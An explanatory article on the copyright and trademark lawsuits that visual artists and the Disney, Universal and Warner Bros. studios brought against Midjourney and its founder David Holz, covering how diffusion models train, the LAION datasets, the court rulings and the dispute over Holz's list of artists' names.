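# David Holz and Midjourney in the copyright lawsuits by artists and film studios

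## Midjourney, David Holz and the lawsuits in outline

Midjourney is a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an AI image generator of the same name. A user types a description of a picture, called a prompt, and the service returns matching images. David Holz, who earlier co-founded the motion-sensing company Leap Motion, founded Midjourney and is its chief executive. The company opened a public beta in July 2022. People first used the generator through Discord, a group-chat service, where they typed prompts into a channel and got the images back as replies. Since mid-2025, Midjourney has also animated still images into short videos.

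In October 2025, Holz's company described itself to a federal court in Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides of a lawsuit must write together. Midjourney said it was a self-funded research lab whose tools "augment and expand the human imagination". It also said it had tens of millions of users, who had made more than a billion images.

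Two groups of copyright owners are suing Midjourney. Visual artists filed a proposed class action in January 2023. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued separately that September. Both groups object that Midjourney copied their pictures to train its models. The artists also object to a list of artists' names that Holz posted on Discord, and the studios also object to the images of their characters that subscribers can generate. No court has yet ruled on whether Midjourney infringed anyone's copyright or whether its training was fair use.

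### How a diffusion model works

Both lawsuits treat Midjourney's software as a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, uses the same type of model.

Training starts from a very large set of pictures with captions. Separate software turns each caption into a list of numbers. The training program then takes a picture and adds random noise to it, like static on an old television. The amount varies from a little, which leaves the picture recognisable, to so much that nothing of it is visible. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption's numbers and a figure for the amount of noise, and estimates the noise. Because the program added the noise, it can compare the estimate with the correct answer. It adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to make the next estimate slightly better, and moves on to another picture.

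Let *x* be the picture, *ε* the noise, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture remains. The network receives √*a*·*x* + √(1−*a*)·*ε*, and training reduces the average squared difference between *ε* and the network's estimate of it.

Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the picture underneath. When the noise is heavy, the caption is almost the only clue, so the network can reduce its error only if its weights reflect what pictures with such captions tend to look like. This is how a word like "cat", or a painter's name, affects the resulting image.

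To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, repeating these steps, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture is left. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt. Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, run the whole process on a compressed form of the image and expand it at the end, which takes much less computing.

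Training produces a file of weights, not a collection of image files. Still, an image that occurs many times in the training data, such as a famous film still, can influence the weights so strongly that the model reproduces it closely. Whether the weights therefore contain copies in the legal sense is one of the points in dispute. The complaint about training does not depend entirely on that question, because a developer normally copies the pictures onto its own machines before training begins.

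LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes lists of captioned images. It collected the web addresses of images and the text that websites had attached to them, then used software to discard pairs whose text and image matched poorly. LAION-400M lists about 400 million pairs and LAION-5B more than five billion. The lists contain addresses and captions but no images, so anyone training a model on the images must download each one from the site that hosts it.

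Court papers often treat these two steps as one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023), the judge in the artists' case described LAION as having scraped five billion images to create the datasets. The distinction matters somewhat for copyright, since a developer that downloads the pictures makes its own copies, no matter who compiled the list. The artists infer from a remark by Holz about large open datasets that Midjourney used LAION's lists. In the studios' case, Midjourney has told the court that its models had to train on billions of publicly available images from the internet, but did not name LAION in that account.

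### The copyright law in play

A US copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies and display or perform it in public. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission or a defence commits direct infringement. Copyright protects particular works and can protect a distinctive character, but not a style as such.

Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives an example from the studios' complaint. A user enters "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" and can then download an image that looks much like Disney's character. The studios say that Midjourney itself reproduces, displays and distributes Chewbacca when this happens. Midjourney answers that the user made the image by writing the prompt. Lawyers call this dispute over who did the copying a question of volitional conduct.

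If the act was the user's, the company may still be secondarily liable for it, through either contributory or vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement means intentionally bringing about infringement by others. Vicarious infringement requires no such intent and applies to a company that profits from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that a federal court refused to treat inducement, or encouraging users to infringe, as a separate claim. The court relied on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited secondary liability for internet service providers.

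A defendant who did copy can still win by establishing fair use. Judges weigh four factors together:

- The purpose and character of the use. A commercial use counts against the defendant. A transformative one, which serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original, counts in the defendant's favour.
- The nature of the copied work. Art and fiction enjoy stronger protection than factual material.
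- The amount used, in proportion to the whole work. Training normally takes entire pictures.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value, which can include the market for licences.

Midjourney relies on the purpose and market-effect factors. It argues that training is highly transformative and that no real market exists for data on the scale its models need. A June 2026 ruling on which documents the studios must hand over gives some idea of how a court applies these factors. Tushnet (2026) recounts in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that Midjourney sought evidence of the studios building similar AI tools, which it would treat as a concession that such tools are transformative. The court was not persuaded, because the purpose factor concerns what Midjourney did with the studios' works, not what the studios do with AI. But it ordered the studios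 to produce documents on their approval of AI-made images of their characters for consumers, because those could be relevant to the market factor.

Courts have begun to apply the four factors to AI training, with mixed results. The law professor Contreras (2026) lists three decisions. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the court rejected fair use, and that decision is under appeal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library out of pirated copies was not. The parties then settled. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence. All three cases were about text, and none binds the judges hearing the claims against Midjourney.

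The artists also rely on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. They say Midjourney's use of their names misleads people into thinking the artists endorse the product (false endorsement), and that the company exploits the distinctive look of their work (trade dress). These claims have their own tests, which depend largely on whether consumers are likely to be confused.

### How a US civil case proceeds

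A case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out the facts they allege and their legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would make the claim plausible. If a claim survives, the judge has assessed only the complaint, not evidence from either side.

The artists' case went through this stage twice. They first brought seven claims against each of three defendants. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023, partly because the complaint did not make clear what each company had done, and allowed the artists to amend it. He ruled on the amended complaint in August 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), he rejected Midjourney's objections to the artists' copyright registrations and to the trademark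 claims. He held that likelihood of confusion should be decided at summary judgment.

A defendant can also file an answer, which responds to the complaint's allegations. Midjourney filed one in the studios' case, and Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) describes much of it as a challenge to the studios to prove their claims in court. Once the answer is filed, either side may ask for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the complaint and answer.

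Discovery comes next and is usually the longest stage. Each side must hand over relevant documents and data and answer questions under oath, and expert witnesses then write reports on the material. In a proposed class action, the judge must also decide whether to certify the class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The plaintiffs must show, among other things, that the group is large, that its members' claims raise common questions and that they can represent it fairly. If Judge Orrick refuses, the artists can continue only for themselves, over far fewer works.

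Either party can then seek summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. Any claims that remain go to trial. Disney and Universal have asked for a jury.

### The two proceedings

| | *Andersen v. Stability AI* | *Disney v. Midjourney* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge William Orrick | Central District of California, Judge John Kronstadt |
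| Filed | 13 January 2023 | 11 June 2025 (Disney and Universal); 4 September 2025 (Warner Bros.) |
| Plaintiffs | Sarah Andersen and other visual artists, for a proposed class | Companies belonging to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery |
| Defendants | Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | Midjourney |
| Claims against Midjourney | Copyright infringement; false endorsement and trade dress | Direct and secondary copyright infringement, in training and in output |
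| Stage | Expert reports due from 8 December 2026; hearing on class certification and summary judgment on 29 September 2027; no trial date | Discovery; motion on contributory infringement pending as of mid-October 2026 |

The artists' case has been delayed repeatedly. A February 2026 order moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment from November 2026 to February 2027. On 28 September the artists won another postponement, which Stability AI had opposed, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a summary on a site that follows AI copyright cases. Judge Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow any more postponements. If the new date doesn't change, he will hear argument on the evidence more than four and a half years after the artists sued.

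The studios' case is newer and has moved faster. In November 2025, Judge Kronstadt joined the two suits "for all purposes, including trial", according to the order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers’ suit v. Midjourney* (2025). He also set a deadline of 19 August 2026 for private mediation, but the litigation continued after that date. On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved a protocol under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos behind versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

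In July 2026, Midjourney moved for judgment on the pleadings to remove the contributory infringement claim. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some of its users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims over the intentional promotion of infringement. If Midjourney won this motion, the direct infringement claims would remain.

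A ruling on fair use may come sooner from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the training of language models. In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the question without a trial. Midjourney sought permission in late October to file a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft (PayAuthors, *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases*, 2026). On 6 November, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). His decision on fair use would not bind either California judge, but both sides in the Midjourney cases could cite it.

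## The artists' claim that Midjourney copied their work for training

### What Holz said about the training data

Holz described Midjourney's training data as "just a big scrape of the internet" in a September 2022 interview with Forbes, before anyone had sued. He said that Midjourney trained on published open datasets, as everybody did, and that "we weren't picky". The artists quoted these remarks in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), where they were almost the only evidence of how Midjourney had trained its model.

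Holz also told Forbes that he had not sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Founder Admits to Using a ‘Hundred Million’ Images Without Consent* (2022) reports his reasons: nobody could collect a hundred million images and know where they came from, no registry of owners existed, and no tool could automatically trace a picture to its owner. He added that it would be "cool" if image files carried the owner's details, a remark the artists omitted from their quotation. He acknowledged that artists could not opt out of training.

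The interview resurfaced on Twitter in December 2022, about three weeks before the artists sued. One artist replied that Photoshop had embedded copyright notices and contact details in image files for years. In the complaint, the artists' lawyers argued that Midjourney could have traced many of the owners, because many of the addresses on LAION's lists lead to a small number of websites that keep ownership records. They conceded that licensing would have been difficult and expensive, and accused Midjourney of avoiding the expense. Holz was probably right that no one could trace every picture automatically, but that is a weak reason for not asking any of the artists.

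Holz also said there were "no laws specifically about" training on material from the internet. The artists called this false. Congress has passed no statute on AI training, but the ordinary right of reproduction covers copying for any purpose, unless a defence such as fair use applies.

Holz came closer to a legal defence in a December 2022 interview with the Associated Press, which Carrier Management (2023) reprinted. He said that people may look at someone else's picture, learn from it and make a similar one, and that banning this would destroy the professional art industry. To the extent that AI learns as people do, he saw little difference, and he thought such learning acceptable "if the images come out differently".

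This is mainly an argument about outputs. A painter can study a picture in a museum without copying it, but a developer has to save the picture on its own machines before training a model on it. That saved copy is a reproduction even if every image the model later makes looks different, so Midjourney still needs a defence for making it.

### Four theories and their dismissal

The first complaint made much the same accusations against Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt, an online gallery with an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. When Midjourney moved to dismiss, the artists set out four ways in which it had directly infringed their copyrights:

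- It scraped and reproduced their images to train its generator.
- It distributed Stable Diffusion, which held compressed copies of the training images, as part of its product.
- It created and distributed a generator that was itself a derivative work, or adaptation, of those images.
- It generated and distributed outputs that were also derivative works.

Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all four theories on 30 October 2023 but allowed the artists to amend their complaint. On the first, he wrote that the artists had offered no facts about Midjourney's own training beyond Holz's remark on open datasets. They had also alleged that Midjourney ran on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained. He could not tell whether they were accusing Midjourney of training a model, using Stability's, or both.

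In their second theory, the artists did not make clear what they meant by "compressed copies". In some passages they wrote as if Stable Diffusion held small versions of the pictures, and in others they described statistical methods for storing them. The three companies replied that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program. The artists later quoted Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive at the time, as saying that the company had turned 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. For five billion images, that is less than half a byte each, too little to store one letter of ordinary text. A model of that size cannot hold a usable copy of every picture, though it may hold some. Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" and, if they meant that the model contained instructions for rebuilding training images in whole or in part, to say so and support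 it with facts.

The artists had also damaged their case on outputs by admitting that an image made from a text prompt was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. They argued that this didn't matter because Midjourney had copied whole works for training, so everything the model produced derived from those works. They relied on *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods*, a case about a business that had played songs from a compact disc and had musicians perform songs live. The appeals court did not require a test of similarity because the music companies had direct evidence of copying.

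Orrick thought the comparison failed as long as the artists' account of copying remained unclear. He also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright, and he doubted that an output could be a derivative work without some resemblance to the original. He wrote that the companies had made a strong case for dismissing this theory permanently. But the artists had alleged that some outputs could pass for an artist's own work, so he let them amend the claim.

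Only the direct infringement claim against Stability AI over training survived. Two of the three original artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works. The third, Sarah Andersen, could sue only over 16 registered collections. Orrick wrote that if the artists could show that users made new works by referring to Andersen's works by name, the inference that her protected work remained in the model might be stronger.

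### The download step and the amended complaint

A month later, the artists' *First Amended Complaint* (2023) added seven plaintiffs and a new defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. The artists now had evidence of which open datasets Holz meant. In February 2022, he had written on Discord that Midjourney had "some private data partners as well as some open ones like laion". Mostaque had written that May that Midjourney was using a model based on LAION-400M. Three Discord moderators whom the artists describe as affiliated with Midjourney had also mentioned LAION, and two of them had named the larger LAION-5B. Holz's message is the strongest evidence, since he ran the company and the moderators may have been repeating what they had heard.

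The artists therefore alleged that Midjourney had trained version 1 of its model on LAION-400M, and version 5 and later versions on LAION-5B. Two plaintiffs, Andersen and the photographer Jingna Zhang, said they held registered copyrights in works on the shorter list, and six plaintiffs said they held them in works on the longer list.

The artists argue that Midjourney itself copied the pictures, because LAION's lists contain only links. Before training, a developer has to download the picture at each address, usually with a program such as img2dataset, and save it. The artists count each saved picture as a first copy. They count the noisy versions made during training as further copies, which is easier to accept for a lightly altered picture than for one that is mostly noise. They also say that the finished model is a copy, because it can reproduce protected parts of their work.

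The download is the simplest of these to prove because it doesn't depend on what the weights contain or what the outputs look like. Alleging it also filled the gap in the first complaint, in which the artists had said that LAION did the scraping on Stability's behalf. The artists had no direct evidence that Midjourney had downloaded the images when they filed. They reasoned that if Midjourney trained on LAION's images, it must have obtained them.

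To support the claim about the finished model, the artists ran two sets of tests on Midjourney 5.2. In the first, they entered the word "chef" alone and then with the names of five plaintiffs, and repeated this with "teacher". They switched off the look that Midjourney adds by default, so that any change would come from the name. The prompts with Andersen's name produced variations on the dark-haired woman in her comic *Sarah's Scribbles*. The prompts with the name of Gerald Brom, a fantasy painter, produced gothic chefs and demonic teachers. The results suggest that the model had linked the names to the artists' work. They are weaker evidence of infringement, because copyright doesn't protect a gothic style. Andersen's result is stronger than Brom's, because copyright can protect a recurring character in its own right.

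For the second set, the artists prompted Midjourney with an image that appeared in LAION-5B and the name of its artist, and gave the image the maximum weight. Software turned the image into a list of numbers, which guided the generator. The artists judged every result substantially similar to the original. Holz had said that this feature took only the "concepts" and "vibes" of an image, so the artists argued that the rest of the resemblance must have come from copies stored in the model.

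That inference is shaky because the user had just supplied the picture, and the numbers may have preserved more of it than Holz's description implied. A comparison with pictures from outside the training data would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the copyright claims survived in 2024

Midjourney and DeviantArt denied wrongdoing (Akers, May 2024, *DeviantArt and Midjourney deny wrongdoing in copyright infringement lawsuit*). Midjourney argued that each artist had to name which registered works it had used for training. It also objected that some pictures in the artists' tests were unregistered, and that the outputs could have come from those pictures or from elements that copyright doesn't protect.

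Judge Orrick rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (12 August 2024). He wrote that the artists did not need to give such detail at this stage, given the size of the LAION datasets and the nature of the products. They had plausibly explained why they believed that their works were on the lists and that Midjourney had trained on them. The tests only had to help make the allegations plausible, not prove infringement, and he thought they met that standard.

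Orrick also let the artists pursue the theory that the model itself contains their works. He reasoned that a work stored in the model as a mathematical representation could still be a copy, but he did not find that Midjourney's model holds such copies. DeviantArt had pointed to a study by Nicholas Carlini, who tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 350,000 of its most duplicated training images and found 109 near-copies among the outputs. That is about one for every 3,200 images, in a sample chosen because memorisation was likely. Orrick declined to weigh the study before the parties had gathered evidence. Carlini's result makes it hard to believe that these models store everything they train on, but one stored work could be enough to support a claim by the artist who made it.

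Two other claims against Midjourney failed. The artists had sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of signatures, watermarks and similar ownership information. Orrick dismissed that claim permanently because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works, though he acknowledged that courts disagree on whether the statute requires an identical copy. He also dismissed a claim of unjust enrichment, because it concerned the same use of the artists' works that federal copyright law already governs, but he let the artists try once more. They filed a second amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, and did not repeat the unjust enrichment claim against Midjourney. The copyright claims over the two LAION datasets and the trademark claims over the artists'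 names and styles remained.

### The dispute over Midjourney's other datasets

Holz's message had mentioned private data partners as well as LAION, and in discovery the artists asked for everything Midjourney had trained on. Midjourney said data from other sources was irrelevant and too burdensome to produce. Lisa Cisneros, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, sided with Midjourney on 27 June 2025.

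The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) denied the artists' request largely because of how they had written their complaint. The artists argued that copying a registered work was unlawful wherever Midjourney had found it. Judge Cisneros replied that they had sued only over works in the LAION datasets and could not use discovery to look for claims they had not made. The artists blamed the narrow wording on inconsistent drafting, but this did not persuade her. She added that whether training on registered works breaks the law was still an open question.

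The artists also wanted the data to answer a fair use argument they expected from Midjourney, that their works made up a tiny share of what it trained on. Cisneros said this argument was based on a misreading of the law. The factor on the amount used compares what the defendant took with the whole copyrighted work, not with the size of the defendant's collection. If Midjourney copied all of a painting, this factor is unaffected by its copying a billion other pictures. The artists didn't get the data, but her reasoning also weakened the defence they had feared.

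But it may not help them much on the factor itself. Cisneros thought a court would probably look at how much of each artwork Midjourney had copied and then reproduced in its outputs. Under that approach, Midjourney could still do fairly well if its model was trained on entire paintings but rarely showed recognisable parts of them.

She still allowed the artists to ask Midjourney about the size and sources of its other data, and to renew their request if they explained concretely why the contents mattered to fair use. In February 2026, the artists filed a third amended complaint, citing further copying found in discovery. The studios have since obtained much broader access in their own case.

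After repeated postponements, Judge Orrick is not due to hear argument on the artists' evidence until 29 September 2027.

### Whether training is fair use

Midjourney's broadest defence is that training is fair use even if it involved copying the artists' pictures. Judge Orrick has not ruled on this. DeviantArt asked him in 2024 to find fair use without waiting for evidence, partly because the datasets were so large, but he refused.

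Midjourney has argued its case in more detail against the studios, saying that training has a transformative purpose and that there is no market for so much data. Runway joined Midjourney's October request to file a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. Midjourney and Runway have an interest in the result of that litigation because they are defendants in the artists' case and need a similar defence.

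The artists deny that the use is transformative. In their first complaint, they said that outputs "add nothing new" to the training images and compete with them for buyers. They argued that anyone who wanted a new picture in a particular artist's style once had to commission or license it, but can now generate one. They also quoted Holz as saying that perhaps 30% to 50% of Midjourney's users were professionals, and that the company was already profitable in August 2022. Those remarks support the argument that the use is commercial. Some of the professionals might otherwise have hired an illustrator, although Holz's figure doesn't show how many.

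*Disney and Universal sue AI firm Midjourney for copyright infringement* (Chen and O'Brien, 2025) reported that large technology companies were increasingly paying for content to train on, which makes it harder to argue that no licensing market exists. But a deal with one large owner is much easier to arrange than permission from millions of separate artists, and Midjourney can argue that only the artists' permission would have met its needs.

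Copyright doesn't protect style, which weakens the artists' argument about lost commissions. A customer who generates a picture in Brom's manner has not necessarily replaced any particular painting by Brom. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about this kind of harm in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which is close to Holz's comparison with people learning from pictures. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison. He reasoned that one person can use a model to produce enormous numbers of competing works, and that the damage to the market could defeat fair use even if no output copied a book. However, the authors suing Meta had not proved such damage.

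Chhabria's approach suits the artists better, since they admitted early on that outputs rarely match a training image. But it would require them to show how image generators have affected their sales and commissions, and so far they have mostly needed only to make allegations.

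## The list of artists' names that Holz posted

The artists' two other claims against Midjourney concern its use of artists' names and don't depend on how it trained its models. Both focus mainly on a spreadsheet known in the case as the Name List, which Holz shared with Midjourney's users in February 2022 as a guide to what they could type into prompts.

### Holz's post and the "leak"

Holz announced a new "style feature" on Midjourney's Discord server. He told users that the team had been "very liberal in building out the dictionary" and that it held mostly artists' names, about 4,000 of them. Then he wrote "here is our style list" and linked to a Google spreadsheet titled "Midjourney Style List". In their *First Amended Complaint*, the artists counted more than 4,700 names on its "Artists" tab.

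The artists dated these messages only to February 2022. But Discord's message ID numbers encode the time of posting, and the number in the artists' link to the list corresponds to about 1:20 a.m. on 12 February in San Francisco. Midjourney did not open its public beta until July, so Holz was writing to early users.

The artists attached a copy of the list to their amended complaint on 29 November 2023. It reached a much wider audience on 31 December, when Jon Lam, a storyboard artist at the games company Riot Games, posted screenshots of the Discord conversation on X, according to Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*. The art magazine Ocula reported 8.1 million views of Lam's post. The spreadsheet's owners soon restricted access, but the Internet Archive had kept a partial copy. Several outlets described the list as leaked, although Holz had posted the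 link himself almost two years earlier and the names had been in a public court file for a month.

Press reports also disagreed about the number of artists, probably because they counted different groups of names. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I. Art*, the court exhibit has 4,700 names, and the larger spreadsheet reportedly has about 16,000 more "proposed additions". PetaPixel's *Court Docs Reveal Midjourney Wanted to Copy the Style of These Photographers* (2024) treated the two groups as one. It listed Ansel Adams and Diane Arbus as appearing under the "Proposed Additions" tab, but described the whole database of some 16,000 names as part of the lawsuit. Fortune (2024) put the total at 20,000 names and styles, roughly the sum of the two groups. The artists are suing over the shorter list. The "Proposed Additions" label suggests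 that somebody had proposed the other names, not that Midjourney had adopted them.

Some reports also described the spreadsheet as a list of artists whose work Midjourney had used for training. The Art Newspaper (2024) mentioned an apparent post in which Holz welcomed the addition of 16,000 artists to the program's training. In the messages the artists quoted to the court, Holz described a dictionary of 4,000 names for use in prompts.

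PetaPixel and Hyperallergic asked Midjourney for comment and had received no answer when they published. Neither Holz nor the company appears to have explained the list publicly in 2024. Midjourney addressed the list in its motion to dismiss, filed on 8 February, and did not dispute that Holz had released and promoted it.

### What else people wrote on Discord

Holz told users that the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". *Magic* is a fantasy card game that employs many illustrators. ICv2, a trade site for comics and games, also quoted him as saying that he had rendered "huge swaths of MTG cards as test sequences". Kotaku, describing screenshots posted by the illustrator Reid Southen, reported that Holz had used the work of *Magic* artists to feed the program. The remark about test sequences doesn't establish that, because rendering a card usually means generating a picture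 of it, and Holz may have been describing Midjourney's output.

Others in the conversations were more direct about the legal risk. Hyperallergic reported that messages attributed to Brad Templeton, a software developer, warned Holz of a possible "copyright problem" with training on real artists' work. If the screenshots are genuine, Holz heard about the risk before the artists sued.

The line that drew the most anger was a suggestion to use scraped datasets and "conveniently forget what you used to train the model". Ocula attributed it to Midjourney's developers. The Art Newspaper attributed it only to a member of the chat and read it as sarcastic, though four other members had responded with an approving emoji. Neither outlet said that Holz wrote it. The line is hard to treat as evidence of company policy without knowing who did.

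### What an artist's name does in a prompt

According to the artists, Midjourney interprets prompts with a type of model called CLIP, which links words to images. Developers train CLIP on captioned pictures until it assigns similar lists of numbers to a picture and its caption. If many captions of gothic fantasy paintings include "Gerald Brom", the numbers for his name end up close to those for such paintings. A user who types his name therefore gets something like Brom's look without describing it.

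Naming an artist in a prompt can strongly affect the image. The artists cited a 2023 experiment by Stephen Casper of MIT and others, who asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "artwork from" each of 70 artists. A CLIP model matched 81% of the images to the right artist, while random guessing would be right about 1.4% of the time. However, they tested a rival of Midjourney, and they judged the images with the same type of model that had guided their creation. That model may have recognised similarities that a person would miss.

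A name on Holz's list does not by itself prove that Midjourney trained on that artist's work. If he took the names from Wikipedia and *Magic*, he could easily have included artists whose work was not in the training data. A name can also affect Midjourney's pictures without being on the list. The artists say five of them are on it: Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski. Jingna Zhang is not among the five, yet her name changed the pictures in the artists' tests. Holz's message about using LAION is much better evidence for the copyright claims than the Name List.

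Midjourney later introduced style references, one of the features listed in the writer Gwern's *‘Midjourney’ directory*. These let users specify a particular look with an image or a code, without naming an artist. The output may still resemble someone's work, but that person would find it harder to argue that Midjourney had exploited their name.

### The false endorsement claim

The artists originally accused Midjourney of violating their rights of publicity, which protect people against commercial use of their identities. Judge Orrick dismissed that claim in October 2023. The five plaintiffs on the list then sued under the Lanham Act. They want to represent everyone on the list whose name users have entered in prompts.

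To win their false endorsement claim, the artists must show that they have a protectable interest in their names and that Midjourney's use of those names is likely to confuse a reasonably prudent consumer about whether the artists endorse the product. They don't have to prove that Midjourney intended to mislead anyone or that any customer was actually confused.

The artists rely on more than the list. In its early instructions, Midjourney advised users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style" and suggested the prompt "A temple by Greg Rutkowski and Ross Tran". The company deleted those pages two weeks after the artists sued. The artists also found images made with prompts naming Andersen and Brom in Showcase, an online gallery for subscribers. Midjourney's printed magazine published prompts naming Brom and Rutkowski, alongside the resulting pictures.

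Midjourney argued that the list was not false, because it accurately identified names that worked in prompts. The artists' lawyers replied in *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant Midjourney, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the list was misleading because it implied that the artists had agreed to the use of their names, not because it implied that the software could imitate them.

Midjourney also asked the judge to consider Holz's remark about Wikipedia and *Magic*. It argued that if he had copied the names from public sources, nobody could plausibly infer that the artists had endorsed anything. In his August 2024 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Orrick refused to use the remark to settle a factual dispute at that stage, because the artists disputed what the conversation meant. Midjourney can raise it again once both sides have presented evidence.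 The argument is reasonable as an account of what Holz was doing, but it would help Midjourney more if the people who saw the names also saw his explanation.

Midjourney's free speech defence relied on *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, which allows an artist to use someone's name in an expressive work unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. Orrick answered that the five artists had plausibly alleged that Midjourney's use of their names was misleading. He also questioned whether promoting a tool that other people use to make art is expressive. The free speech argument seems stronger for a user who titles a picture "After Brom" than for a company that tells its customers to type his name.

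Midjourney may have a stronger argument under *Smith v. Chanel*, which allows a seller to state truthfully that its product copies a named designer's unprotected design. By analogy, "this software can imitate Brom" could be honest advertising. Orrick distinguished the case because *Smith* involved no allegation of confusion over who had made or sponsored the product. He left open whether Midjourney's promotion was misleading or a truthful comparison, and let the claim proceed. He wrote that even if the Name List was not enough, the artists had also relied on Showcase.

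That second source could matter a great deal, because the list is weak evidence of endorsement. ICv2 found that it included Jack Kirby and Rube Goldberg, cartoonists who died decades before Midjourney existed. A prudent reader would be unlikely to conclude that everyone on such a list had approved the product. The instructions and the gallery are stronger evidence because Midjourney singled out a few living artists, although subscribers could still take "by Greg Rutkowski" as a description of a style.

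### Trade dress and the protection of style

The five artists also accuse Midjourney of vicarious trade dress infringement. They must show that the look of their work is not functional, that buyers associate it with them, and that Midjourney's images are likely to cause confusion. Because the claim is vicarious, they must also connect Midjourney to infringement by its users, for example by showing that Midjourney shares control over the infringing images.

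Their descriptions vary in precision. Andersen's includes a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt, usually in black and white. Kaye's covers three-panel comics that are drawn in thin, loose ink lines and tell small stories from the artist's life. Rutkowski's covers only lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, which would fit many other painters.

The artists call CLIP a "trade dress database" because a user can enter a name and get the associated look. This description is loose, since CLIP assigns numbers to words and pictures, and the artists themselves wrote that these numbers do not directly represent text or image data. The diffusion model must also have learned to turn the numbers into a picture. But the claim doesn't require a literal database. It depends on whether the images look enough like the artists' work to confuse buyers, and whether Midjourney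 has enough control over them to be liable.

Midjourney argued that the artists' descriptions were too broad and amounted to a monopoly on styles. Orrick agreed that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", and he found some of the descriptions vague. However, he let the claim continue because the descriptions were sufficient when combined with the sample images, the use of the artists' names and the allegations about CLIP. He accepted that Midjourney might control the images because it had built CLIP into the product and marketed prompts with artists' names.

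The company also argued that an artistic style is functional. Trademark law doesn't let a seller monopolise features that make a product useful, and some courts have extended this to decoration that buyers want for its own sake. Midjourney cited cases about jewellery and keychains. The artists said the jewellery case was different because jewellery is a functional object with a design applied to it, whereas their work has no underlying function. Orrick thought Midjourney had relied on the wrong cases and ignored the usual test, in which courts consider, among other things, whether a design has a practical advantage and whether alternatives exist.

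There may be a stronger form of the objection. The artists describe their styles as "desirable to customers", and people buy a painting largely for how it looks. The more a painting's look is what buyers want, the harder it is to treat that look as merely a sign of who made it.

A more basic doubt is that claiming a style as trade dress might give artists permanent protection for something copyright does not protect. Copyright eventually expires, while trademark rights can last as long as a seller keeps using the mark. The treatise *McCarthy on Trademarks and Unfair Competition* says that courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. Orrick quoted this in a footnote, along with *Leigh v. Warner Bros.*, in which a court rejected a photographer's attempt to treat a photograph as a trademark. He thought such cases did not readily fit a product that allegedly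 works as a trade dress database and whose maker uses the artists' names, and preferred to decide the issue on a full record.

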